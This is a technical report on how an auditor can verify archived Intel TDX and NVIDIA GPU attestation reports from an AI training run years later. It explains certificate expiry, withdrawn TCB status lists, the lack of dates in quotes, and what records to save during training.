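# Verifying Archived AI Training Attestations Years Later, After Certificates Expire and Firmware Is Revoked

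## What a training attestation contains and why it stops verifying

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect a running program from the people who operate the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the data centre's administrators cannot read it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation. The GPU mode needs a processor feature such as TDX to work.

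Hardware of this kind can also sign a statement of its own identity, its firmware versions and the software loaded on it. This statement is called an attestation report, and producing one and checking it from a distance is called remote attestation. The report is usually checked right away, for example by a hospital before it sends patient records to a server, or by a company before it releases the key to its model weights. A developer can also keep the reports from a training run so that an auditor or regulator can learn from them, years later, which machines and firmware the run used. By then some of the certificates will have expired, and the vendors will no longer consider the firmware secure.

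This report uses one example throughout. The company, the training run and the auditor are invented, but the report formats and vendor policies are real. The company trains a model on 128 servers from 1 November 2025 to 1 March 2026. Each server has Intel processors with TDX and eight NVIDIA GPUs, and produces one processor report and eight GPU reports, so one round of reports from the whole cluster contains 1,152. On 1 March 2031, five years after the run ended, an outside auditor uses the archive to check whether the run happened on the claimed hardware and firmware at the claimed time.

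### The processor report

Intel calls its report a quote. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, software inside the trust domain first asks the processor for a TD report, which holds measurements of the trust domain and its security attributes. The software then passes the TD report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program on the same host that runs under SGX, an older Intel feature for protecting single programs. The enclave checks that the TD report came from its own host, then signs it.

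In the version 4 format that Intel documents for its verification library, a quote has a 48-byte header, a 584-byte body and a block of signature data. These are the fields that matter most to the auditor:

| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version numbers of the TDX components |
| MRSEAM | 48 bytes | Measurement of the TDX module, the Intel firmware that manages trust domains |
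| MRTD | 48 bytes | Measurement of the trust domain's initial contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | Measurements that software can extend while the trust domain runs |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Anything the software in the trust domain chooses to put there |
| Signature data | Variable | The signature, with supporting data such as the certificate for the machine's key |

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The processor fixes MRTD when the trust domain starts. The four RTMRs can change afterwards. To record a new item in one, the hardware hashes the register's old value together with the item's hash and stores the result. Software can therefore add to the history in an RTMR but cannot set the register to a value of its choosing.

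A security version number (SVN) is a counter that the vendor raises when it releases a security fix for a component. TEE_TCB_SVN holds sixteen SVNs, one byte each. The processor's own SVN, which reflects its microcode, is in the machine's certificate, so archiving a quote's body without that certificate loses part of the firmware record.

Several fields let the operator link a quote to something specific, such as a model checkpoint. Besides the RTMRs, the body has three 48-byte identifiers that software defines, one for the trust domain's owner and two for its configuration. The most flexible field is REPORTDATA, where Intel suggests putting a random number, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. Training software could put a checkpoint's hash there. The hardware attaches no meaning to the field's 64 bytes, but the signature covers them, so nobody can change them later without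 invalidating the signature.

No field in the header or the body holds a date.

### The GPU reports

NVIDIA publishes less detail than Intel. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the GPU side by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source driver and intercepting the calls that fetch reports and certificates. They tested an H100 in a server with AMD processors and could pass only one GPU at a time to a protected virtual machine, so they did not observe an eight-GPU server like those in the example.

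The extracted report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some component of the GPU's firmware or configuration. Another block identifies the driver and the firmware version. As with the processor, the requester includes a random number in the request, and the GPU signs everything together.

A GPU report describes one GPU. The auditor wants to know that eight particular GPUs worked for one particular trust domain, so something has to tie the eight GPU reports to the trust domain's own report. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for protected computing clusters, puts the GPU's evidence into one combined report for the server and treats the processor as the anchor. This is a company's account of its own architecture, but the arrangement is standard and has a counterpart in the general attestation model described below.

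### From the signature to the vendor's root

A valid signature shows only that somebody held a certain private key. To learn whose key it was, the auditor follows a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain holder.

On Intel machines, the quoting enclave generates the attestation key that signs quotes, and the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) signs a statement about the enclave and that key. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK once the owner has registered the machine, and the owner has to fetch a new one after a firmware update that raises the machine's security level. An intermediate Intel authority signs the PCK certificate, and the chain ends at the Intel SGX Root CA. Despite its name, this is also the root for TDX, as the security company Fortanix points out.

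The NVIDIA chain has five certificates. The lowest certifies the attestation key, which the GPU derives from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture, signs that certificate. The provisioner certificate, the model certificate and NVIDIA's root are above the device identity certificate, in that order.

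Gu and colleagues describe a checking program that discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a complete false chain, including the root. The company's archive could also contain a false chain, so the auditor in 2031 needs the Intel and NVIDIA roots from some other source.

### Who supplies what to the auditor

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard vocabulary in RFC 9334, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical specifications. It divides the work among several roles. The Attester produces Evidence about itself. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the Attester's ability to measure and sign. A Reference Value Provider supplies reference values, the measurements expected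 in the Evidence. The Verifier assesses the Evidence against the endorsement, the reference values and a policy, a step called appraisal, and the Relying Party acts on the result.

In the example, each server is a composite of nine Attesters. The processor is the lead Attester and collects the GPUs' Evidence. The 1,152 reports are Evidence, and Intel and NVIDIA are the Endorsers. The auditor is the Verifier, and the Relying Party is whoever commissioned the audit.

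NVIDIA publishes signed manifests that list the reference values for GPU measurements allowed with each driver and firmware version. For the training software, the obvious source of reference values is the company itself. A matching MRTD then shows that the trust domain started from the image the company described, but the auditor still has to inspect that image to find out what it does.

Intel calls the vendor-signed data that a check requires collateral. For a quote, this is lists of revoked certificates, a file that describes the genuine quoting enclave, and a file called TCB info. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the report to be true. TCB info is Intel's signed list of TCB versions, called levels, each with a status such as UpToDate or OutOfDate. The library compares the SVNs in the quote and in the PCK certificate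 with these levels, picks the highest level that the machine meets in every component, and returns that level's status. NVIDIA's equivalent of the revocation lists is an online service that the checking program queries for each certificate.

The list changes through TCB recovery. When Intel learns of a security problem in a component, it publishes a fix, issues certificates for the fixed version and usually raises the level required for a good status. Intel aims to do this twice a year. One recovery, which concerned only TDX, became public on 10 February 2026, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. That is nineteen days before the example run ends, so the company has to decide whether to update 128 servers during training, and its archive may hold reports from two firmware versions.

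### Why a nonce is not a date

Hardware that signs a report often has no clock that can be trusted. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many protected environments the only clock is outside the protected area, where the operator can set it. The usual substitute for a trusted clock is a nonce, a random number that nobody could have guessed in advance.

Suppose the auditor had been present in November 2025. Her program generates a nonce and sends it to a server, where software in the trust domain copies it into REPORTDATA and the quoting enclave signs the result. When the quote comes back with the same nonce in it, she knows it was signed after the nonce was generated and before the quote arrived. Her own clock gives both times, which are perhaps a second apart.

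The verifier knows when she sent the nonce and when she received the quote, but the quote records neither time. If she passes the quote to a colleague in 2031, the colleague sees 64 bytes that look random and could come from November 2025 or from last week. Her log of nonces would help, but the date would then depend on her honesty and record-keeping, which the hardware's signature does not verify. If the company picked its own nonces, they are no evidence of the date.

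Birkholz and colleagues also describe epoch IDs, which a distributor periodically sends to many machines to include in their reports. An epoch ID need not contain time information, so a later reader again depends on someone's record of when it was sent.

The firmware versions only limit how old the report can be, since a genuine report that lists a certain TDX module cannot be older than that module. But the auditor is worried that someone produced the report in 2030, so she needs proof that it existed *no later than* some date. A trusted timestamp, which is a third party's signed statement that certain data existed at a certain time, can provide that proof.

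Even when a signature is well dated, the values in the report may be much older, and a nonce does not reveal the gap. A quote from February 2026 repeats the MRTD that the processor computed when the trust domain started, which might have been in November. The quote shows what the server loaded at launch and, through the RTMRs, what its software has recorded since, but this does not establish whether the machine spent those months training.

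### How an archived report loses its standing

Expiry is the most predictable problem. Every certificate in the two chains has an expiry date, as does every Intel status list. Intel currently sets its lists to expire 30 days after download.

Expiry does not affect whether a signature is mathematically valid, because the calculation uses only the signed data, the signature and a public key. Intel's library checks expiry separately. It compares a date supplied by the caller with the end dates in the collateral and sets a flag if any has passed. Intel states that this flag alone does not make the function return an error. However, Intel's strict policy requires the flag to be clear, so software that follows the policy will still reject the report.

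An attestation report is about as believable the day after its certificate chain expires as the day before, since nobody has learned anything new about the machine. But once a certificate has expired, its issuer generally stops tracking whether the key is safe, so a thief could use the key for years without it appearing on any revocation list. The auditor should therefore trust an expired chain if she can show that the report existed while the chain was valid, and if she has authentic copies of the revocation lists from that time. For the GPUs, she also needs the revocation responses and manifests. If the company did not save them, she depends on NVIDIA still running both services for hardware that is by then several generations old.

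A change of TCB status also leaves the signature intact. Intel documents the result "out of date" as meaning that quote verification passed but the platform needs a patch. The library classifies this result as non-terminal, so the person checking may analyse it further and still accept it. Revocation of the key or the platform is terminal, and Intel tells callers not to apply a more lenient policy of their own in that case.

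A report can be accurate even if its status is now OutOfDate. If a server reported a TDX module in November 2025, a status that Intel assigned in 2026 does not change which module the server ran. It may change how much protection that module gave, depending on the flaw that Intel fixed. Some status changes involve no specific flaw. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities, and from the next TCB recovery no version of its firmware receives a positive result. Other changes are errors. In 2025, an Intel moderator who posts as Scott_R_Intel told users in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel's service had been "over-enforcing" by mistake, requiring a BIOS update on machines that should have needed only a lighter patch. An auditor who finds OutOfDate against a five-year-old report has reason to look up what the recovery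 fixed before deciding whether to reject the report.

A flaw discovered later can undermine an archived attestation in two ways. The first is a bug that let the operator falsify what went into genuine reports. Suppose researchers find in 2029 that a host could tamper with the measurement registers in the 2025 TDX module. The archived quotes still verify, because the real enclave signed them with the real key, but their contents are in doubt. A timestamp does not help, since nobody disputes the quotes' age. The auditor has to judge whether the bug could have affected the fields she relies on, and whether the company could have known about it during the run.

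The other way is theft of a signing key. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases the owner of a device must be unable to extract its keys, because the owner could use them to forge Evidence. Designs for cloud customers often assume that the owner won't try. Asad and colleagues trust the data centre not to attack its own hardware physically, though they acknowledge that attacks from 2024 and 2025 (BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail) showed current designs to be vulnerable to physical attack. The assumption is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a large cloud provider, but it suits an audit badly, because the company under audit may own the servers and has a motive to forge Evidence.

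With an extracted key, the company could write a quote in 2030 and fill in the firmware numbers of November 2025. The signature would verify, and since a quote contains no date, nothing inside it would look wrong. So once a key may have leaked, a quote signed with it is very weak evidence on its own, even if its certificates are clean. Proof that the quote existed before the leak makes it credible again, so knowing the date helps more here than it does against the measurement bug. But the auditor must also know when the key could first have leaked, and the machine's owner may be the only one who knows that.

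## How long each certificate and status list lasts

The example audit takes place five years after the run, but a legal duty to keep records can last longer. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical and quality-management documentation and EU declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 54 sets the same ten-year period for the EU representative of a non-EU company that sells a general-purpose AI model, but the documents it covers describe the model itself.

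Neither article mentions attestation reports. However, the technical documentation has to describe the computing resources used for training, so a company could include the reports there as support. A company that files them with its machine logs may delete them much sooner, because Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs a high-risk system generates in use for a minimum of only six months.

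The ten years start at release, after training has ended. If the example company releases its model in a hiring product on 1 June 2026, the duty for that product ends on 1 June 2036. If it releases a second high-risk product built on the same model in 2028, that product's records must last until 2038.

A customer's auditor mostly cares about the years when the model is in use. A government checking another country's compliance with an agreement on large training runs might need the evidence for as long as the agreement lasts, since a dispute about an old run could start at any time. Ten years is a sensible minimum to plan for, and very little of what a verifier needs stays valid or available that long.

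| Item | Valid for | Where the verifier gets it | Old versions still available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel device (PCK) certificate | 7 years | Intel's certification service, by machine and firmware level | Not for firmware below the service's minimum |
| Intel TCB status list and quoting enclave identity | 30 days | Same service, by processor type and list number | For about a year after the next recovery |
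| Intel list of revoked device certificates | 30 days | Same service | No, current list only |
| AMD root and intermediate certificates | 25 years | AMD's key service, by product line | Yes, one set per product line |
| AMD chip certificate | 7 years | AMD's key service, by chip and firmware level | AMD makes a new one on request |
| AMD revocation list | No fixed period in AMD's specification | AMD's key service | No, current list only |
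| NVIDIA device certificates | Dates in each certificate | The GPU, through its driver | Not from the GPU after a firmware update |
| NVIDIA revocation answers | Dates in each answer | NVIDIA's online service | No, current answer only |
| NVIDIA reference manifests | Dates in the signing certificates | NVIDIA's online service | As long as NVIDIA hosts them |
| Verdict tokens | Expiry time in each token | The verifier service, at the time of the check | No |

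### Intel's certificates

Intel's Provisioning Certification Service issues the certificates for device keys and distributes the status lists. The sample device certificate in Intel's documentation lasts seven years, from 27 July 2020 to 27 July 2027. With the same term, a certificate issued on the first day of the example run will expire in November 2032, after the audit but well before a ten-year duty ends. The company may have registered some servers earlier, though, and any device certificate from before March 2024 will have expired by the time the auditor opens the archive.

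She may not be able to fetch another copy of the certificate. Intel's service looks up a certificate by the machine's identifier and firmware level, and it returns a 404 error if the level is below the minimum it supports. If Intel raises that minimum past the November 2025 firmware before she asks, she can only use the company's copy.

Most eight-GPU machines have more than one processor. The owner of any multiprocessor server can register it with Intel directly, and Intel then stores the machine's root keys and can derive the certificate again later. Alternatively, the owner can send the root keys with the certificate request, in a file called a platform manifest. Intel then discards the keys as soon as it has derived the certificate, and nobody can obtain that certificate again without the manifest. The certificate's CachedKeys flag shows whether Intel kept the keys.

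The certificates higher in the chain last longer. The Intel SGX Root CA certificate expires at the end of 2049, and the intermediate certificates expire in May 2033.

Intel signs the TCB status lists with a different certificate, and the original one was valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2025. Kimura, a developer with a remote attestation system, asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement would arrive before it expired. Anyone who archives a list therefore has two end dates to record, the list's own and its signing certificate's. A list that Intel signed with the old certificate on 13 May 2025 would have been current until 12 June, but the certificate expired 22 days before that. If the replacement also lasts seven years, it will expire around May 2032.

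Revocation lists are short-lived too. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines a separate list for each of the two intermediate authorities that issue device certificates. A request to Intel's service can specify the authority and the file encoding but not a date, so the service can only return the current list. An auditor who wants to know which certificates Intel had revoked by January 2026 needs a copy that somebody saved in January 2026.

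### Early and standard lists

Each TCB status list contains its issue date and the date of the next update. In Intel's sample, these are 13 April and 13 May 2022, 30 days apart. Intel says 30 days is typical and that it may extend the period to give platform owners more time to install updates.

The same Intel guidance describes how an operator can use the 30 days as a grace period by downloading the current lists the day before a recovery and using them while updating the machines. In the example, the company could have downloaded a list on 9 February 2026, one day before recovery 21, and used it until 11 March. The run ended on 1 March, so every remaining check could have returned UpToDate against an unexpired list that Intel had already replaced. A saved verdict from late February means little unless the company also recorded which list it was based on.

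The longer delay comes from Intel's two release tracks. When a recovery becomes public, the new list is available at once to anyone who sets the request's "update" parameter to "early". The default is the "standard" list, which normally includes the same recovery twelve months later, so a program that does not set the parameter checks machines against requirements that are at least a year old.

Intel numbers the lists by recovery, and a verifier can also ask for a list by its number. If the standard list currently has number M and the early list has number N, the service responds to a request for list k as follows:

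- if M ≤ k ≤ N, it returns the list
- if k < M, it returns the error 410 Gone
- if k > N, it returns the error 404 Not Found

Requests by number were added recently because, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, another recovery can happen within the twelve months. "Early" then returns the newest list, and "standard" returns the list from before both recoveries. Without the number, an operator who had updated to the first recovery but not the second could not get the matching list.

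The number also covers the file that describes the genuine quoting enclave, so both files become unavailable together.

Two versions of a list can have the same number. Intel's "over-enforcing" mistake was in list 19, and Scott_R_Intel announced a corrected version, also numbered 19, for 8 August 2025, almost three months after the original. Two honest verifiers could have checked the same machine against list 19 that summer and got different answers. An auditor needs both the number and the issue date to identify a list.

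### The calendar for the example run

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the dates of the recent recoveries. The last column below follows from the 410 rule, since a list disappears when the next one becomes standard.

| Recovery | Public, on the "early" track | "Standard" | List unavailable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
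| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | When recovery 22 becomes standard |

When the run began on 1 November 2025, list 20 was the early list. Intel dates recovery 18 to September and November 2024, so under the twelve-month rule its list became standard at about the time the run started and stayed standard until May 2026. A program with default settings would therefore have checked the servers against 2024 requirements for nearly the whole run.

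Recovery 21 came 101 days after the run began and required a newer TDX module. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, the required version rose from 1.5.16 under recovery 20 to 1.5.24. If the hypervisor supports the TDPRESERVING feature, the operator can install the new module while the machine runs. Otherwise the server needs a warm reset, which interrupts training.

Suppose one of the company's fifth-generation servers still had module 1.5.16 on 11 February 2026, and the rest of its firmware was current. A quote from that server would no longer be rated UpToDate under list 21, but it would be under list 20 and the standard list. All three lists were available from Intel that day with valid signatures. Intel warns verifiers not to generalise from a result on one track, because it starts enforcing a fix on different dates on different tracks. An auditor who reads "UpToDate" in the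 company's records needs to know which list the company used, because a company that wanted good results could have chosen a list that gave them.

Lists 18 and 19 are already gone, and she can download list 20 herself only until 10 February 2027, when list 21 becomes standard. Intel aims to make such changes at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, which is the next morning in Europe. The company could in principle collect list 20 after the run, but that copy would be newly issued and dated 2026 or 2027. It would show what list 20 requires, but not what the company checked during training.

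More recoveries will follow. Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in the TDX module on 11 August 2026. The most serious could let an attacker who controls the system software escalate privileges and read protected data. It affects module 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, including the version that satisfied recovery 21 six months earlier. Intel did not mention a recovery in that advisory, but in another, for Xeon 6 processors, it stated as of 11 August that "a TCB recovery is planned". If recovery 22 becomes public before the end of 2026, list 21 will normally become unavailable before the end of 2027.

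At Intel's intended pace of two recoveries a year, the early list will be around number 31 at the March 2031 audit, and the standard list around number 29. Requests for any list from the time of the run will return 410 Gone.

Intel's status lists have rows for older firmware levels as well as the current one. The sample from 2022, for example, includes a row dated January 2018 with the status OutOfDate. A 2031 list may therefore still have a row that matches the November 2025 firmware, but it would show the firmware's status as of 2031. Intel also publishes a signed index of list numbers with the date of each recovery. The index would help the auditor confirm the order of events, but it does not contain the lists.

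### AMD

The example servers have Intel processors, but the H100 that Gu and colleagues examined was in an AMD server. AMD's equivalent technology for protecting virtual machines, SEV-SNP, is easier for an archive to handle. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each product line has its own root and intermediate certificates, which last 25 years. The lowest certificate covers one chip with one combination of firmware versions and lasts seven years.

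AMD's Key Distribution System, a public web service, uses a chip's identifier and the security version numbers of its firmware to generate a certificate for each request, instead of storing certificates. AMD accepts version numbers as low as zero, so an auditor in 2031 could request the certificate that matches firmware from 2025 and receive one that is valid until 2038. She needs the chip's identifier because the service cannot list chips.

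A page on the IETF's wiki shows an AMD certificate, fetched on 16 April 2025, that was valid from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2032. AMD backdates the start by one day so that small differences between clocks do not cause errors.

The dates on an AMD chip certificate show when somebody requested it, not when the chip signed a report. The certificate also does not show that the chip ever ran the firmware version it lists, because AMD lets customers fetch certificates for unreleased firmware so that they can update without delay. Only the report's signature links the chip to the firmware.

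AMD's revocation list cannot single out one chip. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and every AMD chip certificate has the serial number zero. The intermediate key also lacks permission to sign revocation lists, so the root signs them, and it can usefully revoke only the intermediate certificate for a whole product line. If somebody extracted the key of one AMD server, the auditor should not expect to find that server on the list. AMD's list is therefore a weaker signal than Intel's lists, which cover individual device certificates.

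AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a different kind of key that large cloud providers can use. AMD issues this key to a provider for one firmware version, and many chips can share it. Its certificate also lasts seven years, and the certificates of the authorities above it last 25, but it contains the provider's identifier instead of the chip's. The provider requests the certificate from AMD, so an auditor without a copy would have to ask the provider.

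### NVIDIA

Each certificate in the NVIDIA chain includes its validity period, so the company can read the dates for all 1,024 GPUs on the first day of the run. It should check every certificate in the chain, because the chain is usable only until the earliest end date.

The lowest certificate's end date matters less than the GPU's firmware. A firmware update changes the GPU's attestation key, so the GPU needs a new certificate. The driver returns the certificates for the current key. If the company updates the GPUs in 2027 and then tries to complete its archive, the certificates it gets will not match the keys that signed the 2025 reports.

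Each signed answer from NVIDIA's revocation service has its own dates and gives one certificate's status at the time of the request. If the service still covers that GPU generation in 2031, the auditor can ask then whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, but not what the service would have answered in December 2025.

The signed manifest of reference values for a given driver version, by contrast, should not change. The risks are that the certificate behind its signature expires and that NVIDIA eventually stops hosting manifests for old drivers, which would make them hard to replace. A round of checks for the example run needs the manifests for each driver and firmware version in use. Even with 1,024 GPUs, that is a small number of files, so they are easy to save.

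### Signed verdicts from verifier services

Many users never handle collateral. They send the report to a verifier service, which appraises it and returns a signed verdict, usually called a token. Intel runs a service called Intel Tiber Trust Authority, and NVIDIA and the large cloud providers have their own.

A token helps a program decide whether to trust a machine now, for example before releasing a decryption key. It therefore has a short life, and its signed content includes the expiry time. An expired token is still a record of the service's verdict.

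The signing key is a bigger problem for an archive. A verifier service replaces its keys from time to time and publishes the current public keys at a web address. Once the service removes an old key, anyone who kept only the token cannot check its signature. If the company also saved the public key, the auditor can check the signature, but she has to trust the company's claim that the key belonged to the service in 2025. A copy of the key page from an independent party would confirm that claim.

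A token also depends on choices that the reader may not see, such as whether the service used the early or the standard list and whether it applied a policy that the customer wrote. A token that records only that a server passed is much less useful in 2031 than the original quote with its collateral, because an auditor can reappraise the quote but not the token.

### When the vendor stops

Intel ends support for a processor in two stages, and both appear in the status lists. The first is the end of servicing updates, when Intel stops providing updates to the broad market, although it may offer extended servicing for a fee. The second is the end of servicing lifetime, when Intel also stops assessing vulnerabilities.

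Intel adds a notice to a list at the next recovery after each date. INTEL-DOC-10000 marks the end of updates, and INTEL-DOC-10001 marks the end of the servicing lifetime. Only the second notice rules out a positive status. The notices appear in the newest list first, so a program on the standard track should receive them about a year later. An unsupported processor can therefore keep a positive status for some time after Intel has stopped looking for flaws in it.

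If the example's Xeons reach the end of their servicing lifetime in 2029 and a recovery follows, the newest list will show no positive status for any of the 128 servers. A server that had installed every fix on its release day will get the same result as one that had installed none, and the auditor can tell them apart only with a list from the time of the run. Intel may also leave such processors out of its public table of recoveries, which may make it harder to find out which fix applied to which model.

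A vendor can also close a whole service, as Intel has done once, with the Attestation Service for Intel SGX. The service handled quotes signed with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's earlier signature scheme for SGX, in which machines signed as members of a group. A customer sent a quote to the service, which checked it against several revocation lists and returned a signed report. According to Intel's specification, the report contained the body of the quote, a verdict and a timestamp, so a customer who kept it had a dated statement from Intel. Version 5 of the report added the number of the TCB list used for the verdict.

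Intel's server sent the report in the body of its web response and the signature and signing certificates in the headers, so a customer who saved only the body has an unsigned copy of the report.

Intel closed the service that checked EPID quotes in April 2025, so a customer who archived quotes without saving Intel's signed reports can no longer submit them to it. The TDX quotes in the example use the newer certificate-based scheme, so anyone who has the collateral can check them on their own computer. If Intel closed its certification service in 2030, the auditor could still verify every quote for which the company had saved the certificates and lists.

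## What to save while the run is in progress

Intel withdraws its old status lists and NVIDIA's revocation service reports only current status, so the company has to build the archive as it trains. One server's evidence from one round, consisting of a quote and eight GPU reports, makes a convenient archive entry. Many supporting files are the same for all 128 servers, so the company can store each of these files once and put its hash in every entry that depends on it.

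### The contents of one entry

| Item | What to save | What fails in 2031 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | The quote and GPU reports, byte for byte, and the data behind the hash in REPORTDATA | There is nothing to check, or the quote no longer points to particular GPUs or a checkpoint |
| Certificate chains | Intel's and NVIDIA's chains, and the chains for the signed lists | The auditor cannot tell whose key signed a report |
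| Revocation data | Intel's root and device lists, and NVIDIA's signed answers | The auditor cannot show that the key was in good standing at the time |
| TCB status lists | The early list, the standard list and any between them, with the matching quoting enclave files | Fully patched servers look the same as neglected ones |
| Reference values | NVIDIA's signed manifests, and the company's own image with its signed measurements | The measurements are hashes of unknown software |
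| Event logs | Every item that software added to the RTMRs, in order | The auditor cannot work out what a final RTMR value stands for |
| Appraisal policy | The signed rules in force, with a version number | "Passed" could mean almost anything |
| Verdict | The full result, with its time and the number and issue date of the list | Nothing shows that the company checked its servers or noticed a failure |
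| Verifier software | The program, its source code and its dependencies | A newer program may reject the old format, or give a different result that nobody can explain |

The data behind REPORTDATA is easy to lose, because signature checks work without it. Suppose each server's training software does the following in every round:

1. It sends a nonce to the eight GPUs, and each GPU signs a report that includes the nonce.
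2. It collects the nonce, the eight GPU reports, the hash of the latest checkpoint and the hash of the server's previous archive entry.
3. It computes a SHA-512 hash of all this data. A SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes long, exactly the size of REPORTDATA.
4. It puts the hash in REPORTDATA and requests the quote.

The auditor can later recompute the hash. If it matches, the company has not substituted another GPU report or checkpoint. If the company has lost even one input, she cannot recompute the hash. Including the previous entry's hash fixes the order of the entries, so removing one leaves a visible break. The previous entry's hash does not prove the date of any entry, which requires a trusted timestamp.

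Intel's terms require production users to keep a local cache of collateral instead of asking Intel for it at every check, and Intel publishes software for this. According to Intel's design guide, the cache deletes a machine's old device certificates before it stores new ones, and it keeps only one status list for each processor type and release track. A daily script should therefore copy every file out of the cache before a newer version replaces it. The script also has to save the response headers, which contain the certificate chains for the status lists and device revocation lists. It should not reformat the files, since changing the spacing in a signed file can break the signature.

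On 1 November 2025 the script would collect lists 18, 19 and 20, and from 10 February 2026 it would also collect list 21. File names should include the issue date, because Intel has published two versions of list 19.

The company should also save each server's platform manifest on the day it registers the server, by keeping the output file from Intel's tool. Some owners need the manifest to request a device certificate again. The tool can read it only once. After that the BIOS stops presenting it, and the only way to get another is a factory reset that gives the machine new keys.

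A recent bug shows why the archive should include the verifier software. According to Intel, its verification library could leave out some security advisories, particularly those about the TDX module, when it checked a machine against the lists from recoveries 18 and 20. The status it reported was correct. Intel fixed the library in release 1.24, late in 2025. If the company checked its servers in November with an older release, its records may name fewer advisories than the auditor finds with a newer one. She can run the old release to confirm that the bug explains the difference and that nobody edited the records.

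### Keylime's durable attestation

The open-source remote attestation project Keylime has already tried to build an archive of this kind. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation sponsors the project, and Red Hat supports it. Keylime normally relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that can sign a server's measurements.

In ordinary use Keylime keeps no history. Its verifier collects a signed report from each machine and compares it with a policy that lists the approved hardware, firmware and software. Once it has a verdict, it overwrites the report. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes an extension that keeps three kinds of record:

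- **Registration records** link two keys. The TPM's Endorsement Key identifies the chip but does not sign reports, so a separate Attestation Key signs them. A Keylime service called the registrar records which Attestation Key belongs to which chip.
- **Policy records** hold every version of the policy, each with its author's signature.
- **Attestation records** hold the TPM's signed report, the boot log, and the log in which Linux lists the files it has measured.

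The signatures on the registration and policy records go into Rekor, an append-only log from the Sigstore project, so nobody, including the person who wrote a policy, can quietly change it later.

To replay an old verdict, a program works offline from the saved records:

1. It checks the registration record's signature against the log and takes the Attestation Key from the record.
2. It verifies the TPM's signature with that key, and looks for repeated nonces or a timer that runs backwards.
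3. It uses the signed report to authenticate the boot and file logs.
4. It retrieves the policy that applied on that date and checks the policy's signature against the log.
5. It compares the records with the policy and gives a verdict.

Red Hat guarantees that the replay gives the same verdict as the original check. The existing verifier code can run the replay unchanged, and other tools can run it too because the records use standard formats.

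Red Hat calls a replay with a different policy in step 4 a "what if" query. Its examples include finding what percentage of machines would have passed under a stricter policy, and when a system was first and last exposed to a vulnerability that became known only later. In the example run, an auditor could check how many of the 128 servers would have failed on 20 February if the policy had required TDX module 1.5.24. Red Hat presented these queries as a future addition that would need only trivial changes.

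Red Hat also argues that attestation records need no protection of their own, because the TPM's signature exposes any change, and the nonces and timer expose the replacement of a record with a copy of an older one. This argument depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. It is weaker for the example run, where the company may own the hardware and TDX quotes contain no timer. The chain of entry hashes in REPORTDATA can partly replace the timer, because a copied entry would not fit the chain. Signatures cannot recover deleted records, so the company should still keep several copies.

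In 2023 Red Hat called durable attestation experimental and expected it to become the default way to run Keylime. Keylime (2025), the verifier's manual, still describes it as optional. An operator has to turn it on, because the settings in Keylime's *Configuration* for a record store, a transparency log and a timestamp authority are blank by default for both the verifier and the registrar. The default boot policy is named "accept-all", so an archived pass under the default settings is not evidence that a server booted approved software.

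As it stands, Keylime would not cover the example run, because its records are built around TPM reports, not TDX quotes or GPU reports. Keylime's *Additional Reading* includes some work in that direction, a paper on attesting AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines with virtual TPMs. The company could still copy Keylime's design, particularly its rule of never editing an old policy.

### How often to attest

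At one round of 1,152 reports a day, the 120 days from 1 November to 28 February produce 138,240 reports.

The quotes and GPU reports take up little space. The header and body of a quote are 632 bytes, and the signature data with its certificate chain brings the total to roughly 5 kilobytes. A GPU report has 64 records, each with a 48-byte hash. The hashes alone take 3,072 bytes, so 4 kilobytes is a reasonable allowance for the whole report. A server that produces one quote and eight GPU reports per round therefore generates about 37 kilobytes each time.

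| Interval | Reports over 120 days | Approximate storage |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 138,240 | 0.6 GB |
| Hourly | 3.3 million | 14 GB |
| Every 2 seconds | 6 billion | 25 TB |

The GPU certificates add about 5 megabytes if the company stores each chain once. The collateral is also small. For example, a sample of Intel's root revocation list is 293 bytes. The virtual machine image will probably take more space than all the daily reports combined.

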